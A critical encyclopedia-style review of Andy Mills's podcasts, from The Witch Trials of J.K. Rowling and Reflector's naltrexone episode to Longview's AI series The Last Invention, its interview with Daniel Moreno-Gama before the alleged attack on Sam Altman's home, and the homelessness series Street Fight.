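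Asking for patience was a fair answer to people who had heard only two episodes, but not to Wynn, who had heard all seven. The makers' best defence is the final episode. Salem's judges were sure they were right, and listeners can apply that warning to Rowling as easily as to her critics, especially after Phelps-Roper has put Wynn's argument to her. Yet the title presents Rowling as the accused, and listeners hear about her troubles for hours before any trans person explains the objection to her views. The series includes the case against her, but Wynn is right that its structure favours Rowling.

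Mills, Boll and Phelps-Roper returned to the criticism in July 2024 with a two-part episode of Reflector, "You Can't Say That". Lewis gave an update on women's sport, women-only spaces and medical transition for minors. In the second part, trans guests, including Noah and the writer Jacob Tobia, gave their views, and the makers played and answered criticisms by Wynn. In the show's notes, collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Reflector*, the makers wrote that The Witch Trials had "millions of listeners" and had enraged some critics. They gave no download count. The American page of Apple Podcasts' *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* shows 11,502 ratings, which indicates a large audience but not its exact size.

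### Reflector and the drug for heavy drinking

Mills and Boll started Reflector in the spring of 2024, recording in Mills's bedroom in small-town Illinois and Boll's studio in Chicago. Phelps-Roper helped with each episode. Subscribers and sponsors, again including FIRE, paid for the show. The team also recorded "Hindsight" episodes, in which they answered listeners' criticism of a story and discussed what they had left out.

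The first episode, "The Sea Change", appeared on 30 April 2024. It is about why so few Americans take "the most promising medications" for heavy drinking, mainly naltrexone, which Mills had already covered for Radiolab in 2015. Drinking releases endorphins, the body's own opioids, which cause part of the pleasure. Naltrexone blocks the receptors they act on, so alcohol becomes less rewarding. American regulators approved it for alcohol dependence in 1994.

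The central source is Katie Herzog, who describes treating her own addiction with the drug. She co-hosts Blocked and Reported, the podcast on which Mills had discussed his departure from the Times a few months earlier, and she appears in the notes as "our friend Katie". The credited experts are Mark Willenbring, an addiction psychiatrist, and Gabrielle Glaser, a journalist who had attacked Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in The Atlantic in 2015. The notes credit nobody from AA or another twelve-step programme, although the episode is partly about the shortcomings of such programmes.

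Herzog's recovery alone can't show that naltrexone works, because people who decide to change their drinking sometimes succeed without it. But researchers have tested the drug against placebo for more than thirty years. In 2023 Melissa McPheeters and colleagues pooled 118 trials of drugs for alcohol use disorder in the medical journal JAMA. For every 11 people who took 50 milligrams of naltrexone a day, about one fewer returned to heavy drinking than on placebo, and for every 18, about one fewer returned to drinking at all. They recommended it as a first-line drug, together with counselling. The episode is right that naltrexone works, but the average benefit is modest, many patients get none, and a typical patient should expect a worse result than Herzog's.

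The notes also link to videos about the Sinclair Method, in which people keep drinking but take naltrexone beforehand, so that the brain gradually stops associating alcohol with reward. Most naltrexone trials tested a daily pill. A Finnish trial published in 2001 switched its 121 patients from daily doses to doses taken when they felt a craving. Naltrexone worked better than placebo among patients who also learned skills for coping with drinking, but not among those whose therapy aimed at abstinence. The method has some support, though much less than the drug itself.

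Evidence supports the episode's claim that doctors rarely prescribe such drugs. According to the notes, under 6 per cent of problem drinkers receive any treatment. Beth Han and colleagues separately analysed the 2019 national drug use survey and found that only 1.6 per cent of adults with alcohol use disorder had taken medication for it.

The comparison with AA is the weakest part. According to the notes, twelve-step programmes have a success rate in the single digits, although it is hard to study, while "more effective medical options" exist. A raw success rate cannot be compared with a drug's advantage over placebo, because the two numbers measure different things. Better evidence was available in 2020, when John Kelly and colleagues reviewed 27 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. Structured programmes that steered people into AA did at least as well as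 other established therapies, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and were better at producing continuous abstinence. About 42 per cent of their participants were abstinent after a year, compared with 35 per cent in the other therapies. The studies did not compare AA with naltrexone, and a patient can use both.

The notes also contain a smaller mistake. They give about 178,000 alcohol-related deaths "from 2020 through 2021", more than from all drug overdoses. The wording suggests a two-year total, but the official figure is an annual average for those years. A two-year total of 178,000 would be lower than the number of overdose deaths, which was nearly 200,000 over the same period.

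Mills, Boll and Herzog recorded a follow-up in June 2024 to respond to listeners' feedback. In October 2025, Reflector's feed advertised Herzog's book on the subject, *Drink Yourself Sober*.

### The history behind a present dispute

Early on, Reflector also examined prosecutors' use of rap lyrics as evidence in "Filthy Slime" (May and June 2024), starting with the 1980s campaign against obscene rock music. "No, You Stole the Election!" (August 2024) traced claims of stolen American elections from 1960 to 2020, including some by Democrats. That November, Mills discussed distrust of the media and some of his own past work with Ben Smith, whose reporting had exposed the doubts inside the Times about Caliphate.

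The show paused in March 2025 while its makers built the company that became Longview, and it returned that winter. Mills and Boll now work with a larger team, and other reporters lead many of the episodes. On its *Reflector* page, Longview describes the show's aim as looking into "how we got here". The longer stories from 2026 mostly look for the origins of current arguments, but some episodes from that year don't fit the aim, such as those on computers made from human brain cells and whether to neuter a dog.

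Mills reported "Propaganda of the Deed" (6 and 13 February 2026) with Ethan Mannello. The title is an old anarchist term for violence meant to inspire a revolt. The first part covers the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago, a series of anarchist assassinations, the government crackdowns that followed, and the founding of the FBI and the American Civil Liberties Union. In the second, protesters against immigration raids explain why they think peaceful methods have failed. The reporters compare them with the earlier anarchists and also look at admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is charged with killing a health insurance executive in 2024. According to the notes, which list the books the team read, such violence often changed the country in ways nobody had intended.

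"Strange Bedfellows" (20 March to 2 April 2026) returns to the subject of The Witch Trials. Over three episodes, the reporter Ben Kawaller asks how gay and transgender people came to share one movement, and whether their aims are still compatible. This time trans people speak from the first episode, among them the early campaigners Dana Beyer and Jamison Green, which addresses one of Wynn's complaints about the earlier series. Later guests include the historian Susan Stryker and Leor Sapir of the conservative Manhattan Institute. But where a history starts can still bias it. The notes to the first episode describe trans activists as "getting in on the action" of an already successful gay movement. Stryker's own research documented a 1966 riot at Compton's Cafeteria in San Francisco, where trans women fought the police three years before the better-known uprising at the Stonewall Inn.

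In September 2026 Emma Pettit applied the same approach to homelessness in "Street Fight". According to its notes, the series starts with Joyce Brown, who fought in the 1980s for the right to live on a New York street corner, then follows the court cases over whether cities may punish people for sleeping outside. It ends with the debate between advocates of more housing and services and those who want stricter enforcement of the law. The notes link to studies of Housing First, the policy of giving people a home before treating their other problems, and to a critique of it by Stephen Eide, one of the guests.

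## Longview and its reporting on artificial intelligence

In March 2025 Mills told listeners on Reflector's feed that his small project with Boll was about to become "a full-fledged independent outlet". He promised new hosts, more podcasts and investigative series, and paused subscribers' payments until the show returned. He mentioned "new resources" without saying who had supplied them, and did not name the outlet. By 2 October it was operating as Longview. That day Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, released an episode about its first new series, which appears in StationLM's *Longview*.

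### The company

Mills is Longview's editor in chief, according to his author page at The Free Press. Reletter's *Longview* lists Boll as head of studio. Boll was on the original team at the podcast company Gimlet and won a Peabody for the music of its series Uncivil. Phelps-Roper stayed with the team. Gregory Warner, who had hosted Rough Translation for NPR, joined to host The Last Invention, and Simon Adler came from Radiolab. Ethan Mannello and Emma Pettit report for the company.

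Longview's page about its founders lists Caliphate among the documentaries Mills made but doesn't mention the correction. On the same page, the company commits to being open about what it doesn't know. Longview wants to win back trust in journalism, and it would have done better to mention the correction there.

Boll tells listeners that advertising and their payments sustain the business. Subscribers choose how much to pay to hear the shows without advertisements, and they can hear some series in full before the public does. FIRE and Ground News, which compares how different outlets cover a story, sponsored all eight main episodes of The Last Invention. By April 2026 the clothing company Quince was advertising too. Longview also earns a commission when listeners subscribe to Waking Up, Harris's meditation app, through a link in its notes from July 2026. Harris had been a guest on The Last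 Invention nine months earlier.

### Why Longview reports on disagreements

Longview says in its mission statement that "understanding why and how people disagree is often more valuable than picking sides". The company calls itself politically independent and promises to treat unpopular ideas with respect. Mills presents this as a remedy for distrust of the press. In the March 2025 announcement, he said that Americans trusted journalists even less than Congress. Gallup's polling partly supports him. In 2024, 31 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media and 34 per cent trusted Congress, but when Gallup asked about the honesty of different professions, television reporters ranked above members of Congress.

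Mills mainly blames conformity and social media. In *How AI Will Save Humanity*, a November 2025 interview with Digital Disruption, he said that nobody he worked with at The New York Times wanted to publish anything false, but that they feared angering people they liked on Twitter and worded articles accordingly. He thinks the paper's newer leaders are trying to change this, but that many subscribers now expect a left-leaning paper and feel betrayed when it isn't one. He discussed similar issues with Weinstein in *Former NYT Producer on Groupthink in Journalism*, a podcast interview for The Dispatch whose listed topics included "policing curiosity", "woke McCarthyism" and the outsized power of young journalists. Mills saw the newsroom firsthand, but he is hardly a neutral witness, because he resigned during a campaign against him on Twitter.

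Mills is more hopeful about the remedy. He told Digital Disruption that American newspapers recovered from the exaggerations of the 1890s partly because the new owner of The New York Times found that factual reporting could attract readers and advertisers. He also said he had asked ChatGPT for a good-faith explanation of why people were upset with Rowling. He found the answer more nuanced than the articles that came up on Google, and wondered whether journalism deserved to lose its audience to AI.

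A listener who works in a field close to AI had started The Last Invention and objected, in a comment at Blocked and Reported, to its debate between people who fear AGI and people who want it soon. Both groups "believe the hype", the listener wrote, so they are essentially on the same side. This is a serious problem for this approach and for any journalism built around disagreement. A reporter has to decide who belongs in the debate before treating its members fairly, and if they all share an assumption, being fair to each of them leaves it untested. Mills chose participants by their influence, which is a good reason to report what people believe but doesn't show whether they are right. He told Digital Disruption that the sceptics were not shaping the conversation closest to the technology, and that Longview would come back to them.

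### The Last Invention

Longview released the first two episodes of *The Last Invention* on 2 October 2025 and finished the main run on 20 November, after eight episodes totalling about seven hours. Warner hosts the series, and the credits list Mills first among the seven people who reported and produced it. The title echoes a 1965 remark by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, because it could design even better machines itself.

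The series opens with a tip alleging a conspiracy in Silicon Valley. The tip leads the reporters to what they call a much bigger story, the race to build AGI within a few years. The next four episodes explain how the race began, starting with Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines might one day surpass human intelligence and take control.

The third episode covers a long dispute over how to build AI. For decades, most researchers wrote explicit rules for their programs to follow. A smaller group, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, preferred neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their internal connections. Mills was surprised by how little respect these researchers received in their own field before neural networks became the basis of almost all modern AI. Neural networks are harder to understand than written rules, because nobody can look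 through billions of connections and see why a network gave a particular answer. Hinton and Bengio later became two of the best-known people warning about the technology.

In the fourth episode the reporters ask why Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had all warned about AI, went on to lead companies racing to build it. Mills told Digital Disruption that each man came to believe somebody would build AGI anyway, and that humanity would be safer if he built it first. Mills does not think greed fully explains their decisions. He compares them to religious believers, whom a critic can challenge without assuming that they are faking. Some of his evidence comes from former OpenAI employees, who told him that colleagues talked over lunch about the danger of destroying the world. That is good evidence about the staff but weaker evidence about the executives, who stood to gain money and power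 from the same belief. Mills himself noticed that in 2023 Altman asked Congress to regulate the industry, while the hearing Altman attended in 2025 was mostly about beating China.

Mills had found eight or nine ways of dividing up the people in the AI debate. The series settles on three camps and gives each an episode:

- The "doomers" want to stop. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, make their case. As Mills summarises it, a less intelligent species rarely controls a more intelligent one.
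- The "scouts", including the philosopher William MacAskill and the game theorist Liv Boeree, think the danger is real but that it is probably too late to stop. They want governments, universities and journalists to start preparing now, with tests, regulation and plans for widespread job losses.
- The "accelerationists" want to go faster. Some argue that excessive caution has made society stagnate. Alex Williams, a socialist, told Mills that machines could free millions of people from mines, factory lines and cleaning toilets, and that this matters more than not knowing what those people would do next.

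The scheme is useful because it groups people by what they think should be done rather than by party politics, so a socialist and a venture capitalist can both be accelerationists. It also puts everyone who wants to stop AGI under one name, from authors seeking a treaty to people who would consider violence.

Longview added interviews after the main run. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein discussed the politics of AI in December 2025. In January 2026 Mills interviewed Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, and Joe Allen, the technology editor of Bannon's show. Bannon and Allen wanted the government to break up the largest technology companies and force AI laboratories to disclose more about their work. They also opposed any federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Bannon called the companies' leaders "broligarchs" who were pushing "techno-feudalism". His alarm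 supports Mills's remark two months earlier that fear of AI had not yet become a cause of the left or the right.

The series' episode on AI sceptics, released on 20 February 2026, is its longest at 76 minutes. It distinguishes three positions that people often treat as one. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, thinks the AI boom is a con by the technology industry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to be powerful but thinks institutions will adopt it slowly, as they did earlier technologies.

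This only partly answers the listener's complaint, because it came four months after the launch and outside the eight episodes that Longview recommends to newcomers. Mills had already told Digital Disruption that he could find no evidence for Zitron's view that language models can't do anything useful. AI systems released since then have proved Mills right. Narayanan's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns how fast people and organisations change, so a more capable model does not refute it.

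At the start of The Last Invention's episode *The AI Doomers*, Mills thanked listeners for making the series a success by sharing it, but he gave no audience figure. Another comment at Blocked and Reported praised the first two episodes but said Longview had come late to a subject that needed "a lot more critical attention". In April 2026 the feed carried a Reflector episode about computers made from brain cells, followed by the interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, which was still the latest episode in June.

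### What Mills thinks about AI

Mills says his job is to help each camp make its best case, so he avoids joining one, but he has described his own leanings. Most of his friends were doomers when he began, and in the spring of 2025 his views were somewhere between theirs and the scouts'. By November he found the accelerationists persuasive too. He could imagine a future in which any of the camps got what it wanted, and had decided to keep "a complete, open mind".

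The possibility of human extinction interests Mills most, partly because of his upbringing. As a child he believed that God's apocalypse would probably come in his lifetime, and leaving that faith gave him what he calls an allergy to anything apocalyptic. He therefore took notice when sober scientists began to sound like prophets, especially Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since 1972. This is a sensible reason to investigate their claims, but it also explains a weakness of the series, which tends to treat an expert's dramatic change of mind as evidence in itself instead of judging it by the argument behind it.

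Mills is more definite about the economy. He expects disruption to jobs to come "a lot faster than we think" and suspects that the enormous investment in AI will turn out to be a bubble in one way or another. He compares today's chatbots to the electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, whose visitors could not have foreseen how much society would come to depend on electricity, though some days he doubts the comparison. He also talks to ChatGPT about history and religion while he makes dinner, and it worries him that he once would have phoned a friend instead.

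### The interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama

In January 2026 Mills's team was also looking for people who thought violence might be justified to stop AGI. On a Discord server called Stop AI, they found Moreno-Gama, a 19-year-old community college student from Texas. His username came from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and he had asked whether he would get banned for talking about violence. When a Longview reporter asked him to elaborate, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione. Mills wrote in Longview's newsletter that the team was covering all sides of the debate and was surprised when Moreno-Gama agreed to talk.

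Mills and Moreno-Gama spoke remotely in late January, and Mills called him "Discord Dan". Moreno-Gama said he had grown up watching YouTube and moved from the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro to Bernie Sanders, then to videos by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of AI. His account closely resembles Caleb Cain's in Rabbit Hole, though there is no viewing history to check it against. Moreno-Gama found that opponents rarely answered Yudkowsky's main arguments. When he kept raising the subject at home, his mother suggested he join an organisation, and in 2024 he joined Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

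Mills put to Moreno-Gama a common accelerationist argument, that nobody voted on whether Gutenberg should build a printing press. Moreno-Gama answered that Gutenberg had not announced a one-in-four chance of killing everybody. He wanted regulation and perhaps a moratorium on new data centres, and said that people must exhaust peaceful methods before considering violence. Mills asked whether they should then stop extinction by any means necessary, and Moreno-Gama said "no comment" after a long pause.

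Near the start of The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), Mills asks Moreno-Gama whether it would be "wise" for someone to kill Altman, and listeners hear only the answer "No". In the fuller answer, played later in the episode, Moreno-Gama says that the companies have unlimited resources, that one person would not make much of a dent, and that killing Altman would be impractical. He was rejecting the idea as ineffective rather than wrong, and Mills had invited that kind of answer by using the word "wise".

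On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Moreno-Gama, by then 20, near OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Authorities said he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). They also said he was carrying a document in which he gave the names and addresses of other AI executives and urged people to follow his example.

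Longview released the recording on 16 April. On the same day The Free Press published an article by Mills, *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, a longer version of the newsletter. Mills wrote that Moreno-Gama had seemed in January to be "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old", and that Moreno-Gama's assessment of the risk was similar to that of many leading AI researchers. Mills overstated the agreement, though fear of extinction is not fringe among them. Moreno-Gama thought extinction was likely, whereas when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

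The interview raises the question of whether Longview should have warned anybody. Neither the episode nor the newsletter mentions Longview warning OpenAI or the police, or discussing whether to. American law does not generally require journalists to report remarks like Moreno-Gama's, and he had mentioned no plan or date. He also told Mills that his post was meant to be provocative. Many people write similar things online, and few would speak to reporters who passed their names to the police. But there was some reason for alarm. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) recounts that about two months before the interview, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because a man had threatened to go to several of its offices. Given what Longview knew in January, staying silent was defensible. Since it chose to publish the interview after the attack, it should have explained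 how it made that decision.

Publication raised other problems. The podcast's title calls Moreno-Gama "Sam Altman's Attacker", although no court had convicted him; the Free Press headline was more careful. Longview also quoted from the document he was allegedly carrying, which spread an appeal for further attacks more widely, though Mills reported that Yudkowsky and Pause AI had condemned the violence. Mills invited listeners to judge for themselves Moreno-Gama's mental state in January, but a short, edited conversation is poor evidence of anyone's mental health, and it can't show his condition in April.

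The case also started an argument about the movement's language. Fortune quoted a warning that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. The headline above a report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, called the suspect an "AI doomer", the name Longview had given to the whole camp. The Last Invention cannot have started the suspect's interest in the subject, because he had joined Pause AI more than a year before its release.

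He faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. At a hearing on 8 July 2026, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of ordinary prosecution), but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

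### Street Fight and other work in 2026

Longview also covered other subjects that year. In March Mills interviewed Adam Swart, whose company, Crowds on Demand, pays people to demonstrate. Swart argued that most large movements have rich backers and that his firm is more open about it, a view that suits his business. Mannello reported on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and asked whether they make the public better informed or reward people with inside knowledge. In July Phelps-Roper began Book Keeper, a series in which she returns to stories from the Bible as a former believer. Boll produces it, and Mills is one of the editors.

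Street Fight, the series on homelessness, was Pettit's first work in audio. Its three parts came out between 9 and 24 September and last a little over two hours in total. Mills produced it with Mannello, Boll and Adler. The second part, "Cruel & Unusual", is named after the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled in a case from Boise, Idaho, that a city could not punish people for sleeping outside if they had nowhere else to go. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2024, in a case from Grants Pass, Oregon, and left cities free to enforce bans on sleeping outside.

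The third part includes guests from both sides. Iain De Jong, who advises governments on ending homelessness, and Mark Horvath, who films interviews with homeless people, appear alongside Traci Park, a Los Angeles council member, and Stephen Eide of the Manhattan Institute. The first part is less balanced, because Eide, a critic of Housing First, is the only guest listed in the notes on the Rockwell feed, so one side's expert introduces the history that the later argument depends on.

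The evidence that Housing First keeps people housed is stronger than a debate between two camps might suggest. A Canadian trial assigned about 2,000 homeless people with mental illness to either Housing First or the usual services. In the last six months of the study, 62 per cent of the Housing First group were housed the whole time, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The policy's effects on addiction and mental health have been much less clear, and critics such as Eide have a stronger case there.
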